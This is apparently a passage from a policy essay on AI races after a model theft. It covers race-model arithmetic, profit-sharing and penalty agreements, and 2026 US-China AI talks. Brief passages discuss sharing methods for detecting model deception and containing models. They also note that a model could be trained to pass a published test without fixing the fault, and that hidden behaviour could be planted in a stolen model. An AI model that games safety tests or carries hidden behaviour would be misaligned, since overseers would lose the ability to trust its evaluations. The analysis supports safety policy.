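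In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.1, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the safety level from 0.125 to 0.5 and reduces the chance of disaster from 87.5% to 50%. The victim can be more careful with the same lead because the thief has less reason to take risks to overtake it.

The same equations show how much the two would have to share. At an enmity of 0.8, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. If the winner gives the loser a share t of its prize, the winner keeps 1 − t and the loser has 0.2 + t. The new enmity is then 1 − (0.2 + t)/(1 − t). The table assumes that both sides make the promise and that nothing is lost in the transfer.

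| Share given to the loser | Enmity afterwards | Victim's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 33% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 37% | 0.10 | 1 | 0% |

A small share hardly helps when the lead is so short. The promise also works better if both sides make it. If only the victim promised to share, it would have to offer 60% to reach a safety level of 0.5, because the thief would still keep everything if it won.

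Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the same model and found that joining it would benefit companies in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race was more dangerous. The companies also rarely wanted to leave after learning one another's capabilities. That is encouraging, since both the victim and the thief would learn about each other's capabilities from a theft. But the result depends on the companies believing that the winner will pay.

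Rival states have less reason to believe a promise to share profits. The winner would owe the payment only after it had won, when it might be too powerful for anyone to force it to pay. A third of the winner's profits also can't compensate a government that fears military domination. Alexander illustrates how quickly an advantage could grow: if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American one would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Paying the thief may also encourage more thefts.

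Two states could more easily share the gains along the way than after one of them has won. Plan A raises the ceiling for both countries together, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity. If the thief and the victim were both American, they could use an ordinary contract, as Uber and Waymo did. Waymo's shares in Uber gave it a small interest in Uber's success.

### Giving the thief safety methods

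The victim could also help the thief to be careful. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. American officials considered whether to tell the Soviet Union about them. Better Soviet locks would help protect Americans from a Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rebellious officer. But the details might help the Soviet Union defeat the American locks or reveal something about the weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in general terms in a public speech, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt the idea.

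He could share the idea without handing over a lock. A developer could do the same by explaining how it tests for deception or contains a model during research. It could also give the thief something more useful by publishing the faults it found when it tested the stolen model. The thief could read about them without admitting the theft, and the developer wouldn't need to know who the thief was.

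This could considerably weaken the pressure on the thief to cut safety. If the published results cut the necessary testing from two months to two weeks, a thief four months behind would spend 17% of the time left after set-up on testing, instead of 67%. If the stolen model also tripled the pace of the thief's research, the thief would lose one month of ordinary progress to testing instead of four.

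Unlike a lock on a nuclear weapon, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful, a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a hacker or an army. The victim could improve the stolen model by sharing such a method. The thief could also train its model to pass a published test without fixing the underlying fault.

The victim can reduce this danger by choosing what to share. Methods for containing a model, or for detecting when it is hiding something, mainly prevent accidents. General training methods are riskier to share. The thief may still suspect a trick, particularly if it already worries that the victim planted hidden behaviour in the stolen model. The thief would trust a test it could run itself more than a list of results.

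Unlike the other arrangements, this one doesn't require the thief to promise anything, so the victim might do it even if talks failed. It makes careful testing easier, but a thief with no reason to test, such as a criminal gang, still wouldn't have one.

### Agreements with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for penalties. It uses a simulated race like the one in Han's earlier work, except that players can first agree to develop safely. Signing is voluntary, but the other player or an institution penalizes a player who signs and then breaks the agreement.

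Han and colleagues compared this with punishing every unsafe player. Blanket punishment can do harm when the risk is low, because it holds back fast development that would have benefited society. Voluntary agreements with penalties led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered. Players could still go fast when that was worth the risk and use an agreement to protect themselves when it wasn't.

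The agreement needs the penalty because without it, a thief could sign, wait for the victim to start three months of tests, and then overtake the victim. If signing is voluntary, the victim can also learn from a refusal, since a thief that rejects even a mild agreement probably doesn't intend to be careful.

Agreements would be less likely to work after a real theft than in the simulation. The simulated players learn over many races which strategies work, while a victim and a thief may have one race and no time to learn. In the simulation, someone also notices the breach and imposes the penalty, which is the hardest part of an agreement between two states. The results also give no support to the White House accord between the American companies, which has no penalties.

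### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments also made AI part of their trade talks, holding a first session in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House preferred to call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

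If a stolen model escaped from the thief and attacked computers in the victim's country, the thief's government could use the incident channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But it might have to reveal the theft to do so. The fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

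Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more ambitious agenda for the November talks. China and the United States would agree on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. A thief could comply without admitting the theft if reports had to cover only what the model did, and not where it came from.

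US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said earlier in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. That resembles McNaughton's speech more than Plan A. Exchanging practices might help a thief that wanted to test, although a rule about release wouldn't cover a stolen model that the thief used only in its own research.

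Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also told reporters that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI, but when asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech).

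The promised second round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned. In the same article, Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Public reports don't make clear whether the second round took place.

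Even if it did, a binding deal was a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Shenzhen understanding has no text, no agreed definitions and no known way to check it, so the talks would have to go much further before they could restrain a victim and a thief.

### What would make the promise hold

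Each side needs to detect a broken promise soon enough to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for long enough gains a lead that its rival can't undo. Chip monitoring can reveal a large new training run, but it probably can't show whether the thief tested a model properly before using it on a few hidden machines. Inspectors would need to see test records and talk to staff to find that out. In return, the victim would have to open its own laboratory to inspectors, just after the theft had made it more secretive.

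The penalty has to last longer than the stolen model stays useful. If the thief is punished only by losing the model, it has little to lose once its own models have almost caught up. Suppose skipping two months of tests is worth 2 to the thief, there is a 50% chance that someone finds out, and sanctions would reduce its payoff by 0.5 a month. The expected penalty matches the gain only if the sanctions last at least eight months, but the stolen model in the example above would be useful for at most five and a half.

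The United States already withholds many of the chips it could threaten to cut off. It tightened its restrictions again on 16 November, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could still buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times. A thief gains nothing by keeping its promises if it will lose its chips anyway, so Washington would have to offer some access that it could later take away. That would be hard to defend at home after a theft.

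The AI talks are part of the trade talks, so both governments have other penalties available, which China could use against an American victim that broke its side of the deal. But the link also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end an AI agreement that both sides had kept. The trade truce was due to run only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

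Both sides also need to fear the same disaster, and that fear isn't obviously shared even within the United States. In November Trump called the technology "almost completely good", but added that it needed watching. The same week Alexandr Wang, one of the three people behind the sabotage proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine humans controlling a far more capable superintelligence, VOA reported.

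The more a thief fears an accident, the smaller the penalty for skipping the tests can be. If the tests would spare the thief as much harm from accidents as it gains by skipping them, no penalty is needed. If they would spare it half as much, the sanctions in the example must last four months. If the thief thinks an accident would hurt only other people, the sanctions must last the full eight months.
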